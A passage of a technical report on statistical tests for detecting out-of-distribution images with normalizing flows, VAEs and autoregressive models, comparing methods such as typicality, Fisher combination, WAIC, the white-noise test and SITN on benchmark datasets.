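| Glow, Adam | 0.699 → 0.853 | 0.875 → 0.972 | 0.884 → 0.971 | 0.875 → 0.974 |
| Hierarchical VAE | 0.488 → 0.663 | 0.958 → 0.988 | 0.938 → 0.984 | 0.950 → 0.989 |
| **CIFAR-10 against SVHN** | | | | |
| PixelCNN++, model 1 | 0.646 → 0.768 | 0.641 → 0.656 | 0.683 → 0.780 | 0.657 → 0.705 |
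| PixelCNN++, model 2 | 0.650 → 0.772 | 0.707 → 0.724 | 0.730 → 0.823 | 0.724 → 0.785 |
| Glow, RMSProp | 0.865 → 0.950 | 0.794 → 0.862 | 0.868 → 0.954 | 0.851 → 0.938 |
| Glow, Adam | 0.862 → 0.948 | 0.766 → 0.837 | 0.861 → 0.952 | 0.859 → 0.933 |
| Hierarchical VAE | 0.868 → 0.962 | 0.734 → 0.775 | 0.860 → 0.956 | 0.818 → 0.913 |

Fisher's method beat both of its components in six of the ten rows, both when testing one input and when testing two. It did worst when one component was near chance. For the RMSProp Glow on FashionMNIST, adding a near-chance typicality score lowered the AUROC from 0.911 to 0.860. The result for the hierarchical VAE on FashionMNIST is less certain. The score statistic beats the combination in the table, but an appendix to the same paper gives 0.834 for the typicality score and has the combination winning. Results from five retrained models agree with the table,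 averaging 0.953 for the score statistic and 0.922 for the combination.

The score statistic is the better test on FashionMNIST, and typicality is usually better on CIFAR-10. A developer without OOD data can't know which to trust, so the combination is mainly useful as a safeguard against choosing the worse one. It was never worse than the weaker test and seldom much worse than the stronger one. With other models, it can fall further below the stronger test. For a mixture of 50 Gaussians fitted to CIFAR-10 and tested on SVHN, typicality scored 0.676, the score statistic 0.351 and the combination 0.610.

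On CIFAR-100, the combined test beat both of its components for all five models on single inputs, but its best AUROC was only 0.588, or 0.622 with two inputs.

Whether the score statistic or typicality varies more between training runs depends on the dataset. Across five hierarchical VAEs trained on CIFAR-10 and tested on SVHN, the standard deviation of the AUROC was 0.026 for the score statistic and 0.003 for typicality. Across five trained on FashionMNIST and tested on MNIST, it was 0.008 for the score statistic and 0.025 for typicality. The score statistic's AUROC can also change within a single training run. Two checkpoints of the RMSProp Glow had the same test likelihood on CIFAR-10, but the score statistic's AUROC on SVHN was 0.794 for the first and 0.689 for the second, while typicality's barely changed. With the second checkpoint, the combination had a lower AUROC (0.828) than typicality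 alone (0.853).

### Fisher's method or a density estimate?

Fisher's method beat the density estimate in eight of ten comparisons for single inputs and seven of ten for pairs. This fits Bergamin and colleagues' objection that a density estimate doesn't account for direction. Fisher's method beat DoSE with its original, model-specific statistics in four of eight comparisons.

Dauncey and colleagues found the reverse with different statistics. They compute a separate gradient norm for each of Glow's 1,353 layers, because the norms differ by orders of magnitude and a few layers would otherwise dominate. They then fit a normal distribution to the logarithm of each norm and add up the log densities. Over 20 pairs of image datasets, this method had an average AUROC of 0.852 on single inputs, compared with 0.790 when they combined the layers by Fisher's method and 0.726 for the typicality test.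 They suggest that the density estimate is less affected by the correlation between neighbouring layers. They also used two-sided p-values, which lose the advantage of testing in one direction. *OOD Detection with immature Models* (2025) scores inputs with the same layer-wise gradient norms.

### Screening many inputs

Suppose a developer screens 10,000 images, of which 100 are OOD, using a test with a 1% false-alarm rate and a 31% detection rate, roughly Glow's rate on SVHN. The test flags 31 OOD images and 99 ordinary ones, so 76% of the flagged images are false alarms (own calculation). This percentage matters more than the test's false-alarm rate to someone who has to review every flagged image.

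The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, from 1995, controls this share:

1. Compute a p-value for each of the m inputs and sort them from smallest to largest.
2. Choose a target level α, such as 10%.
3. Find the largest k for which the k-th smallest p-value is at most αk/m.
4. Flag the k inputs with the smallest p-values, or none if no k qualifies.

With ten inputs and α = 10%, the cutoffs are 0.01, 0.02, 0.03 and so on. If the three smallest p-values are 0.004, 0.024 and 0.028 and the rest are above 0.2, the procedure flags all three inputs because the third p-value is below its cutoff of 0.03, even though the second is above its cutoff of 0.02. Because the cutoffs depend on the whole set, the procedure is better suited to cleaning a dataset than to screening a stream of inputs that need immediate answers.

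The procedure controls the false discovery rate, the expected share of false alarms among the flagged inputs. Bergamin and colleagues describe this as a guarantee on the share of ordinary inputs that get flagged, which is a different quantity. If 900 of 1,000 inputs are OOD and a test flags all of them plus 90 of the 100 ordinary inputs, only 9% of the flags are false alarms, even though 90% of the ordinary inputs are flagged.

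Their own CIFAR-10 experiment shows the opposite case. For α below 0.2, the procedure flagged five images, all of them ordinary CIFAR-10 images. The false-alarm rate was only five in 7,000, but every flag was wrong. P-values of zero are a likely cause. An ordinary image has a 1 in 3,001 chance of exceeding all 3,000 held-out images on a given statistic, so 7,000 images and two statistics should produce about 4.7 zeros (own calculation). A single zero makes X² infinite, and the procedure then flags the image at any α. With the 1s restored, an image with the minimum p-value on one test and 0.5 on the other would have a combined p-value of about 0.002, far too high to be flagged among so many images.

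The procedure can't compensate for a weak test. If 100 of 10,000 inputs are OOD, α = 10% and the p-values are perfectly accurate, a two-sided test would find about 74 of the OOD inputs when their scores are shifted by four standard deviations, but fewer than one on average when the shift is two (own calculation).

The procedure also needs many held-out inputs. With n held-out inputs, the smallest possible p-value is 1/(n + 1), and flagging R of m test inputs requires p-values no larger than αR/m (Hennhöfer and Preisach, 2026, *Between Resolution Collapse and Variance Inflation*). With 3,000 held-out inputs, m = 10,000 and α = 10%, the procedure can flag inputs only if at least 34 qualify together. Flagging a single input would require 99,999 held-out inputs (own calculation). Adding random noise below the minimum p-value removes this limit, but whether an extreme input is flagged then depends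 partly on chance. Smoothing the held-out scores with a density estimate avoids this randomness but gives up the exact guarantee.

### One held-out set for many inputs

All the p-values in a screening usually come from the same held-out set, so they are not independent. If that set happens to contain few extreme inputs, every new input looks more suspicious. Bates and colleagues show that, with a held-out set of size n, the p-values of two ordinary inputs have a correlation of 1/(n + 2). This is small for large n, but its effect accumulates over many inputs.

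Fisher's method produces too many false alarms when a developer uses it across inputs to test whether a set contains any OOD inputs, because the p-values share one held-out set and its errors accumulate. With three times as many test inputs as held-out ones, a nominal false-alarm rate of 5% becomes 20.5% in large samples. For the worst tenth of held-out sets, the rate is at least 71.7%. Combining two statistics for one input, as Bergamin and colleagues do, doesn't accumulate errors across inputs in this way.

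The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure remains valid for conformal p-values. Bates and colleagues prove that these p-values have a form of positive dependence under which the procedure keeps the false discovery rate at or below α. The correction for arbitrary dependence that *Multiple Testing Framework for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022) describes is therefore unnecessary, and it would make the cutoffs almost ten times stricter for 10,000 inputs (own calculation). Conformal p-values followed by Benjamini–Hochberg remain a common method in 2026, and *Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python* (2026) presents a software package for conformal anomaly detection.

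The guarantee is an average over possible held-out sets, though, and a developer has only one. With 3,000 held-out inputs and a threshold of p ≤ 0.01, the actual false-alarm rate is between about 0.7% and 1.4% for 95% of such sets. With 200 held-out inputs, the range is about 0.1% to 2.7% (own calculation from the distribution that Bates and colleagues give).

When the stakes are higher, Bates and colleagues raise the p-values so that they are valid for, for example, 90% of held-out sets. With 1,000 held-out inputs, one version of this adjustment raises a p-value of 0.025 to 0.038 and the smallest possible p-value from 0.001 to 0.0046, so the test detects fewer out-of-distribution inputs. A related problem is that the false discovery rate is an expected value, so even when it is controlled, the share of false alarms in a particular screening can be much higher. *Everywhere Valid Bounds on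 False Discovery Proportions in Conformal Inference* (2026) addresses this problem.

None of these guarantees holds if the ordinary inputs drift away from the held-out ones. Hennhöfer and Preisach study the usual remedy of giving more weight to held-out inputs that resemble the current ones. The weights raise the smallest possible p-value. With 3,000 held-out inputs, a new input that carries ten times their average weight can't get a p-value below 0.0033, about ten times the unweighted minimum (own calculation).

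## Testing the model's latent noise instead of its likelihood

A normalizing flow learns to turn training inputs into latent codes that look like independent draws from a standard normal distribution. A developer can therefore test a new input by checking whether its code looks like that noise. Autoregressive models have no latent code, but their errors in predicting each pixel can serve the same purpose.

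### The annulus test

The simplest check, the annulus test, uses only the length of an input's code z. Draws from a standard Gaussian in d dimensions lie at a distance of about √d from the origin, so the test flags an input if | ‖z‖ − √d | is large. This is close to a typicality test that leaves out the log-determinant.

Choi and colleagues tried the annulus test in 2018 as a baseline, using Glow trained on CIFAR-10, where the theoretical radius √d is about 55.4. The latent codes of CIFAR-10, SVHN and CelebA images formed shells with smaller mean radii, between 42 and 54. The radius of real Gaussian noise has a standard deviation of 0.7, so 54 is two standard deviations too short and 42 is 19 standard deviations too short (own calculation). The test had an AUROC of 0.744 on SVHN, but only 0.229 on CelebA and 0.123 on ImageNet, whose images lay nearer to the theoretical radius than CIFAR-10's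 own.

Nalisnick and colleagues gave the annulus test a better chance by setting its margin with their bootstrap. With Glow trained on FashionMNIST, it flagged 96% of NotMNIST batches at M = 2, compared with 8% for the typicality test, and all of them at M = 10. But it flagged no MNIST batches at M = 2, 10 or 25. With Glow trained on CIFAR-10, it flagged 87% of ImageNet batches at M = 2, compared with 64% for the typicality test, but only 35% of SVHN batches at M = 25, compared with 100%. They suggest that the typicality test gains information from the volume term, which the annulus test leaves out.

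The annulus test is more useful when the flow's codes fit its Gaussian better. Osada, Takahashi and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Reconstruction Error and Typicality-based Penalty*, trained Glow on CIFAR-10 with randomly shifted and mirrored images, and the distribution of code lengths peaked close to √d ≈ 55.4. On single inputs, the annulus test then had an AUROC of 0.849 for CelebA and about 0.90 for photographs of bedrooms, living rooms and towers. A developer can check the fit on held-out data and replace √d with the measured mean radius if the two differ.

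### The ensemble score that nobody could reproduce

Choi and colleagues' main proposal was a different score, the Watanabe–Akaike information criterion (WAIC). It takes several separately trained models, in their case five, and penalizes inputs on which they disagree:

WAIC(x) = mean of log p(x) − variance of log p(x),

where the mean and variance are taken across the models, and a low score is suspicious. For CIFAR-10 against SVHN it had an AUROC of 1.00, compared with 0.075 for the likelihood of a single model.

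The result puzzled the researchers who found it, because in a toy experiment with Gaussians, WAIC was highest at the origin, just like the likelihood, and so could not detect atypical points there. SVHN's codes also lay closer to the origin than CIFAR-10's, so WAIC should have accepted them. They proposed that the radii of SVHN and CelebA codes varied more from model to model, which made the variance term large.

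Nalisnick and colleagues could not reproduce this. With five of their own Glow models, SVHN's scores overlapped with or exceeded CIFAR-10's. They switched to the original optimizer and stopped training early, as Choi and colleagues had done, but neither change helped. Later attempts with CIFAR-10 as training data also failed.

| Source | Models | SVHN | CelebA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choi and colleagues | Glow | 1.00 | 0.997 |
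| Wang and colleagues | VAE | 0.14 | 0.64 |
| Osada and colleagues | Glow, five variants | not tested | 0.504 |
| Bomatter and colleagues | Continuous flows | 0.332 | 0.450 |

Bomatter and colleagues examined the variance term directly and found it similar for SVHN and CIFAR-10. They suspect modern flow training gives more stable likelihoods than Glow, which would leave little disagreement for WAIC to detect.

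WAIC also subtracts a squared quantity from an unsquared one, so the same models can give opposite rankings depending on the units, which makes replication harder. Suppose five models disagree about an image with a standard deviation of 100 nats. In nats, the penalty is 10,000, far more than the gap of 2,290 between SVHN and CIFAR-10. In bits per dimension, the penalty is 0.002 and the gap is 1.075 (own calculation). These weaknesses make WAIC a poor choice for a new detector.

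### Deviations that cancel

Even with a well-fitted flow, the length of a code is only one number, so a code can be too long in one part and too short in another and still have the right length overall.

Osada and colleagues found this in adversarial images made with the Carlini–Wagner attack. Every image fooled their CIFAR-10 classifier, but the annulus test detected them with an AUROC of only 0.511. They split each 3,072-number code into parts of 2,688 and 384 numbers, following the order in which Glow sets parts of the code aside. The larger part had a greater norm than it does for ordinary images, the smaller part had a slightly lower one, and the two differences cancelled.

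Their remedy uses the whole code. In exact arithmetic, a flow f recovers any input perfectly from its code, but computers round numbers at every step. The reconstruction error ‖x − f⁻¹(f(x))‖ is at most

L · ‖δ_z‖ + ‖δ_x‖,

where δ_z and δ_x are the rounding errors in the two directions and L measures how strongly the inverse can magnify a small change near x. Osada and colleagues argue that training images lie on a thin surface in image space, and that L is large just off this surface because the density changes abruptly there. A large reconstruction error then suggests an OOD input.

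They also add a deliberate error, which grows with the distance from the annulus. The penalized reconstruction error (PRE) is

‖ x − f⁻¹( z + λ ξ z/‖z‖ ) ‖, with ξ = −sign(‖z‖ − √d) · ((‖z‖ − √d)/√d)².

This moves the code towards the annulus before decoding it. With λ = 50, the value used for CIFAR-10, a code whose length is off by the usual 0.7 moves by 0.008. The codes of images changed by a stronger adversarial attack had a median length of 63.9, and a code of that length moves by 1.16, about 140 times as far (own calculation).

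| Training data | OOD images | Annulus test | Reconstruction error | PRE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CelebA | 0.849 | 0.925 | 0.936 |
| CIFAR-10 | Carlini–Wagner | 0.511 | 0.961 | 0.950 |
| CIFAR-10 | Average of 11 sets | 0.795 | 0.949 | 0.963 |
| TinyImageNet | CelebA | 0.975 | 0.467 | 0.956 |
| TinyImageNet | Carlini–Wagner | 0.519 | 0.924 | 0.924 |
| TinyImageNet | Average of 10 sets | 0.887 | 0.799 | 0.974 |

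In PRE, reconstruction error detects the adversarial images that the annulus test misses, and the penalty detects the portraits that reconstruction error misses on TinyImageNet. But on ImageNet photographs of 224 × 224 pixels, reconstruction error alone reached 0.947 on CelebA, and the penalty added almost nothing.

These numbers are probably somewhat optimistic because Osada and colleagues chose λ after comparing AUROCs on CelebA and on adversarial images, which a developer without OOD data can't do. For TinyImageNet against CelebA, increasing λ from 10 to 500 raised the AUROC from 0.800 to 0.984.

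The theory is also weaker than the results. The formula above gives only an upper limit on the reconstruction error, so the error can be large when L is large, but it doesn't have to be. For inputs far from the training data, such as random noise, Osada and colleagues suggest that tiny densities in latent space cause extra rounding errors, but neither encoding nor decoding uses the density. Without the penalty, the score also depends on the precision of the arithmetic, so switching to higher precision would shrink the errors it measures.

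### The white-noise test

Wang and colleagues had taken a different approach in 2020, reasoning that a model trained on limited data may be unable to turn photographs into fully independent noise. White noise is a weaker requirement because its values must have equal variance and be uncorrelated, but may still depend on each other in subtler ways.

Their test treats a 32 × 32 colour image as a sequence of 3,072 values, read row by row, and works as follows:

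1. Train an autoregressive model such as PixelCNN++.
2. For each value in a new image, subtract the model's expected value given all the earlier ones, and divide by the usual size of this error. The result is a sequence of residuals T₁, …, T_d.
3. For each chosen lag l, estimate the autocorrelation, which is the average product of residuals l places apart: ρ̂_l = (1/(d − l)) Σ T_t T_{t+l}.
4. Add up the squares to get the Box–Pierce statistic, Q = d · Σ ρ̂_l².
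5. Flag the image if Q is higher than a threshold set on in-distribution data.

With an accurate model and an in-distribution image, each residual averages zero whatever the earlier values were. Its product with any earlier residual therefore also averages zero, so the autocorrelations are zero. The white-noise test should suffer less from modelling errors than the likelihood does, because it needs the model to predict only the mean of each pixel correctly rather than the whole distribution.

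For images, Wang and colleagues use only lags that are multiples of 96, the number of values in one row, so they compare each value with those directly below it. Other lags would mostly add noise. They stop at a lag of 1,200, which leaves 12 lags, and report that other limits give similar results.

If the residuals were independent and normal, Q would follow a chi-squared distribution with 12 degrees of freedom, which has a mean of 12 and a 1% threshold of 26.2. A true autocorrelation of 0.1 at one lag would add about 31 to Q, enough to cross that threshold in most cases (own calculation). But white noise need not be independent, and when it isn't, the usual distribution may be wrong for a fixed number of lags, as Shao (2009) points out in *Testing for white noise under unknown dependence and its applications to goodness-of-fit*. This is a good reason to take the threshold from held-out images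 instead.

Wang and colleagues give an example of what the norm misses. They choose T₁ and T₂ at random on a circle of radius √2 and repeat the pair until the sequence is full. The squares average exactly 1, so the norm is √d and the sequence passes any test of the norm. But each value equals the one two places before it, so the lag-2 autocorrelation is 1. The image version of the test would also detect it, because 96 is even. Each of its 12 lags would add about 3,072 to Q (own calculation).

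### A linear model does as well

Wang and colleagues also ran the test without a neural network. If the covariance matrix of the training images is LLᵀ, with L lower triangular, then

W = L⁻¹(x − μ)

is white noise for in-distribution images with mean μ. This is the same as fitting one multivariate Gaussian to the pixels. In a third version, they fitted the linear model to what a VAE fails to reconstruct. The table gives AUROCs for single inputs, with the training data before each arrow. The deep autoregressive model is PixelSNAIL for TinyImageNet and PixelCNN++ for the rest.

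| Pair | Deep autoregressive | VAE (64) + linear | VAE (512) + linear | Linear only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 → CelebA | 0.97 | 0.64 | 0.61 | 0.67 |
| CIFAR-10 → SVHN | 0.83 | 0.67 | 0.88 | 0.95 |
| CelebA → CIFAR-10 | 0.85 | 0.93 | 0.88 | 0.90 |
| CelebA → SVHN | 0.93 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| TinyImageNet → CIFAR-10 | 0.85 | 0.92 | 0.94 | 0.92 |
| TinyImageNet → SVHN | 0.62 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
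| Average | 0.84 | 0.86 | 0.88 | 0.90 |

The linear version has the highest average, only slightly above the VAE versions. The typicality test averages between 0.70 and 0.76 with the same four kinds of model (all averages were calculated for this report).

The linear case also makes the two tests easy to compare, because both start from the same residuals, W. A Gaussian's log-likelihood depends on the image only through ‖W‖, so the typicality test ignores the order of the residuals, which the white-noise test uses. Using this order accounts for the whole improvement in AUROC for CIFAR-10 against SVHN, from 0.76 with the typicality test to 0.95 with the white-noise test.

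The white-noise test with a VAE scored at least 0.60 on all ten of the OOD sets for CIFAR-10, which included digits, traffic signs, random pixels and constant images. The typicality test with the same VAE scored below chance on four of them. With PixelCNN++, the white-noise test did better than the typicality test on six sets, worse on three and equally well on one.

A Gaussian fitted to pixels does not represent faces or house numbers, so if it can separate these datasets, they must differ in simple ways, such as how strongly neighbouring pixels correlate. Wang and colleagues conclude that a high score on the usual benchmarks does not show that a deep model has learned what its images depict. The Gaussian's likelihood also fails on SVHN, as badly as that of any deep model, so the failure reported in 2018 may not be specific to deep networks. When Wang and colleagues matched the texture of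 the two datasets and changed only the content, the linear version fell to 0.60, while the VAE versions stayed at 0.80 or more.

The linear version is an easy first test for a developer because it needs only a covariance matrix and a few sums. A deep detector is worth using on a given problem only if it outperforms the linear version.

### Testing the code for normality and independence

Later work returned to flows to test groups of inputs. In *Revisiting Flow Generative Models for Group-wise Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Jiang, Sun and Yu (2022) projected latent codes in random directions and compared the projections with a normal distribution, using tests such as Kolmogorov–Smirnov. They added a two-sample version for flows that fit their training data imperfectly. Zhang and colleagues instead estimated the KL divergence between the codes and the normal distribution.

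In May 2026, Bomatter and colleagues applied the idea to single images. Because the Gaussian factorises, one code with 3,072 numbers is equivalent to 3,072 independent draws from a one-dimensional standard normal distribution. A single image therefore supplies a large sample. Their method, Signal in the Noise (SITN), checks the two properties that such a sample should have:

1. Run a continuous flow backwards to turn the image into its code.
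2. Sort the D numbers in the code and compute the Anderson–Darling statistic, which compares their distribution with the standard normal and gives extra weight to the tails.
3. Compute the code's power spectrum, which shows how strongly it repeats at each frequency, and divide the standard deviation of the spectrum by its mean. For white noise this ratio is about 1, and any regular pattern raises it.
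4. Convert both statistics to quantiles on held-out images, and take the higher one as the score.

With z₍₁₎ ≤ … ≤ z₍D₎ as the sorted numbers and Φ as the standard normal distribution function, the Anderson–Darling statistic is

A = −D − Σ ((2i − 1)/D) · [ ln Φ(z₍ᵢ₎) + ln(1 − Φ(z₍D+1−i₎)) ].

The statistic averages 1 for ordinary noise and exceeds about 3.9 in 1% of cases. The code with one coordinate at 55.4 and the rest at zero has a typical norm, but its statistic is about 1,190. An ordinary noise draw with every coordinate made positive, which passes both the typicality test and the score statistic test when tested as a single input, also scores about 1,190 (own calculation).

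The spectral part of the test detects dependence between neighbouring values, which the norm and the Anderson–Darling statistic miss because they ignore order. Sorting an ordinary draw from smallest to largest, for example, leaves both unchanged but makes neighbouring values almost identical, which raises the spectral ratio from about 1 to well over 10 (own calculation). On corrupted photographs, the Anderson–Darling part was better at detecting changes in brightness, and the spectral part was better at detecting motion blur and pixelation.

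Both statistics take almost no time to compute once the latent code is available, and the flow does not have to compute a likelihood. The combined score needs calibration because, if the two quantiles are independent, flagging every image whose higher quantile exceeds 0.99 gives about 2% false alarms rather than 1%. Bomatter and colleagues split the held-out data in two, using one half to compute the quantiles and the other to set the threshold for the combined score. Their measured false-alarm rates closely matched the intended rates.

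Their formal guarantee is much looser than that. With 5,000 held-out images, an intended rate of 1% and 90% confidence, it only ensures that the false-alarm rate is at most about 14% (own calculation). Computing conformal p-values by ranking new scores against those from the second half would give an exact guarantee on average, without extra computation.

### Results in 2026

Bomatter and colleagues trained one flow on each of three datasets and compared the methods on the same models, except that WAIC used five.

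| Training data | OOD images | Typicality | DoSE | WAIC | SITN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 0.790 | 0.802 | 0.332 | 0.946 |
| CIFAR-10 | CelebA | 0.421 | 0.432 | 0.450 | 0.671 |
| SVHN | CIFAR-10 | 0.954 | 0.984 | 0.745 | 0.986 |
| SVHN | CelebA | 0.995 | 0.997 | 0.736 | 0.996 |
| CelebA | CIFAR-10 | 0.688 | 0.717 | 0.609 | 0.910 |
| CelebA | SVHN | 0.656 | 0.776 | 0.449 | 0.986 |

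SITN had the highest AUROC on five of the six pairs and was within 0.001 of DoSE on the other. Correcting the likelihood for how well an image compresses as a PNG file worked fairly well for CIFAR-10 against SVHN (0.782) but very poorly for CelebA against SVHN (0.077).

On the 19 kinds of corrupted CIFAR-10 images, SITN averaged 0.85, compared with 0.78 for DoSE and 0.69 for the typicality test. Its lead over DoSE was largest on corruptions that leave a regular pattern, such as JPEG compression (0.97 against 0.65) and pixelation (0.95 against 0.59). DoSE was better on seven of the 19, including lowered contrast and most kinds of added noise. SITN's worst result was 0.60, for lowered contrast, which is still above chance.

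At strict thresholds, SITN also wrongly flags ordinary photographs that have large areas of uniform background. The flow fails to turn these areas into noise, even in CIFAR-10 images, so they stay visible in the latent code and trigger the Anderson–Darling part of the test. Bomatter and colleagues suspect that the network's UNet architecture is the cause.

The drawback appears among the highest scores. In the CIFAR-10 and SVHN test sets, only 18 images reached the maximum score of 1, meaning they matched or exceeded the most extreme held-out image on at least one statistic. Even if all 18 were from SVHN, they would be only 0.07% of its 26,032 test images, whereas an ordinary CIFAR-10 image has about a 0.04% chance of reaching that score. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, an AUROC of 0.946 would correspond to a detection rate of about 48% if the scores were normal with equal spreads (own calculation,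 assuming the full test sets). Most of the 150 highest-scoring images were from SVHN, a better result than with the typicality test or DoSE, but SVHN also made up 72% of the pool.

### Why OOD codes keep a pattern

Bomatter and colleagues motivate the test by stating that a perfect flow produces Gaussian noise if and only if its inputs come from the training distribution. This is true of whole distributions, but it does not imply that any particular OOD image has an unusual latent code.

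The mathematics alone doesn't guarantee that. Rotating every code of a perfect flow gives another perfect flow with the same likelihoods and norms, because rotation doesn't change a standard Gaussian. But a suitable rotation can turn the code with one coordinate at 55.4 into one whose values look like ordinary noise. That input would fail SITN with the first flow and pass with the second, while the typicality test would give the same result for both.

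So SITN works because of the particular flows that training tends to find. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2020), in *Why Normalizing Flows Fail to Detect Out-of-Distribution Data*, found that flows learn correlations between nearby pixels and generic ways of turning images into codes. Such a flow removes the correlations it learned from its training images, so the code of an image with different correlations would keep some of the image's structure. In Bomatter and colleagues' pictures, the codes of the house numbers that failed the spectral check had a visible checkerboard pattern, which fits this account. Wang and colleagues saw much the same in their residuals, where the outlines of faces were clearer after training on CIFAR-10 than after training on portraits.

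## What a pass or a rejection can prove

A test is consistent against an OOD source if its detection rate approaches 100% as the batch grows. Nalisnick and colleagues offer a proof that the typicality test is consistent unless the source's typical set lies inside the model's. This exception covers far more than sources that closely resemble the training data.

As M grows, the average negative log-likelihood of a batch from a source q converges to its mean, so the gap that the test measures converges to

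| E_q[−log p(x)] − H |.

The limit depends on q only through the mean negative log-likelihood of its inputs under the model, so larger batches don't help if that mean equals the entropy, however different the inputs look. In that case, at a false-alarm rate of 1%, the test detects large batches from q about 1% of the time if q's log-likelihoods are as spread out as the training data's, and about 20% of the time if they are twice as spread out (own calculation).

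### How different a missed source can be

Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem (2021), in *Entropic Issues in Likelihood-Based OOD Detection*, split this mean into a misfit term and an entropy, like the cross-entropy of the training data earlier:

E_Q[−log p(x)] = KL(Q ‖ P) + H(Q),

where P is the model's distribution and H(Q) is the source's own entropy. A source with low entropy can therefore have a very large divergence and still match the model's entropy. Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem point out that the typicality test takes account of the entropy of the training data but not of the incoming data, which leaves it open to such cases.

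For example, suppose the model is the standard Gaussian in 3,072 dimensions, and the source produces copies of a single point with Gaussian noise of standard deviation 0.1 in each dimension. If the point lies about 55.1 from the origin, the mean negative log-likelihood of the copies equals the model's entropy. This happens because the source's entropy is about 7,074 nats below the model's and its divergence from the model is also about 7,074 nats, so the two cancel. In the typicality test, a random copy scores as more typical than a random draw from the model about 91% of the time, because the copies' log-likelihoods vary much less. A Kolmogorov–Smirnov test on the log-likelihoods would detect the narrow spread in batches of a few dozen copies (own calculation).

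Adding noise to real images can also put them in this blind spot. Kim and Yoon (2026), in *Mitigating the Likelihood Paradox in Flow-based OOD Detection*, added Gaussian noise to SVHN's house numbers and scored them with Glow trained on CIFAR-10. The one-sided likelihood test had a very low AUROC when the noise was weak, but the AUROC approached 1 once the standard deviation of the noise passed about 0.01. At some noise level in between, the house numbers must have about the same mean log-likelihood as CIFAR-10 photographs. The typicality test would lose most of its power at that level, unless the spreads of the log-likelihoods differed.

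Nalisnick and colleagues accept this limitation as a consequence of making the test general. They also expect the test to miss more out-of-distribution data when the model has higher entropy, since a larger typical set can more easily contain the typical set of another source. This fits the later finding that the test did worst with models trained on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, the most varied datasets.

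### No single statistic detects everything

Replacing the log-likelihood with another statistic changes which OOD distributions a test fails to detect, but it will still fail on some. Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath (2021) prove this for tests of a single input in *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models*, even when the developer knows the true in-distribution density exactly. For any statistic that gives the same value to many different inputs, there is an OOD distribution for which the detection rate equals the false-alarm rate at every threshold.

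The proof constructs such a distribution. It groups all possible inputs by their value of the statistic, then rearranges the probability within each group without changing the group's total. This changes the distribution of the inputs but not the distribution of the statistic, so no threshold on the statistic can separate the new distribution from the original.

Their example uses a standard Gaussian in two dimensions, where the log-likelihood depends only on the distance from the origin. They construct two OOD distributions from its draws:

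- Wherever the two coordinates have opposite signs, flip the sign of the second. The point (1.2, −0.5) becomes (1.2, −0.5 × −1) = (1.2, 0.5), and no point has coordinates of opposite signs any more.
- Move every draw onto the diagonal line where the two coordinates are equal, keeping its distance from the origin. The same point becomes roughly (0.92, 0.92).

Both changes are obvious in a scatter plot, but neither changes any distance, so the distribution of log-likelihoods stays exactly the same. The one-sided test and the typicality test therefore detect both changes only at chance level.

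Larger batches don't help a test that looks only at these log-likelihoods. A batch test on the points themselves would help, because flipping the signs raises the correlation between the coordinates from 0 to about 0.64 (my calculation). The theorem concerns the worst case for a fixed statistic, so any claim to detect OOD inputs without restricting what they are must be false. This applies to DoSE and the tests on latent codes too, because they also end in a single score. Some statistics may still be better than others against the OOD inputs a developer is likely to meet.

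The typicality test can do better than chance even when the one-sided test does not. In discussing this example, Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath write that it cannot, because subtracting a constant entropy only shifts and scales the log-likelihoods. But the typicality test also takes an absolute value, which folds the two tails together. It is at chance if the in-distribution and OOD log-likelihoods have the same distribution, as in their example, but a one-sided AUROC of 0.5 doesn't require the distributions to match. If both are normal with the same centre but the OOD log-likelihoods have twice the spread, the one-sided AUROC is 0.5 and the two-sided AUROC is 0.70, as calculated earlier.

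### Is the model wrong about OOD images?

Researchers also disagree about why the test works. In 2018, models gave images of house numbers higher likelihoods than the photographs they had trained on. One explanation is that the models were right, and the true distribution of CIFAR-10-like photographs has high density around house numbers but so little volume there that house numbers practically never occur. Bishop's rule would then fail even with a perfect model, and the typicality test would be the proper replacement. Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath call this the typical set hypothesis.

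They argue that the models were wrong. Nobody would expect to draw a house number from the distribution behind CIFAR-10, even with infinitely many draws, so house numbers probably have zero density under that distribution. If so, the distributions behind CIFAR-10 and the house numbers have disjoint supports, and a model trained on CIFAR-10 that gives house numbers any density has made an error.

Nalisnick and colleagues' 2019 paper makes a narrower claim than the hypothesis, about the model's typical set. Whether the true distribution has the same shape is a separate question. The paper's claim is hard to dispute, since the model assigns high likelihood to images of house numbers but never generates them.

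A model can be nearly perfect by average log-likelihood and still rank every OOD input above every in-distribution input. Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath give an example with a million in-distribution inputs, all equally likely, and 10,000 OOD inputs with a true probability of zero. If a model divides 1% of its probability evenly among the OOD inputs and the rest evenly among the in-distribution inputs, each OOD input has a probability of one in a million, and each in-distribution input has 0.99 in a million. 99% of the model's samples are still in-distribution, and its average log-likelihood on in-distribution data is only 0.01 nats below that of a perfect model. With 100 OOD inputs, 0.01% of the probability is enough to produce the same ranking, and the gap shrinks to 0.0001 nats.

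In this example the OOD inputs are at most 1% more likely, whereas Glow's average gap for SVHN is 2,290 nats. High dimension explains the difference. Suppose both kinds of image fill regions of uniform density in 3,072 dimensions, and the model puts 1% of its probability on the OOD region. A gap of 2,290 nats then requires the OOD region to be only about 47% as wide as the in-distribution region in each dimension (own calculation). The error would still raise the training loss by only 0.01 nats, out of roughly 7,400 for an average CIFAR-10 image, so training on likelihood puts almost no pressure on the model to correct it.

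On this account, the typicality test corrects for a known error. If a model wrongly gives some OOD images very high likelihoods, those likelihoods will be far from the training average, and a two-sided test will flag the images. Estimating how common each likelihood value is, as DoSE does, should correct the error further. Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath also trained a PixelCNN++ to assign lower density to OOD images, and this didn't lower its likelihood on in-distribution images. So a model can fit in-distribution images equally well without the error, but ordinary training doesn't produce such a model.

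### Arguments against overlapping supports

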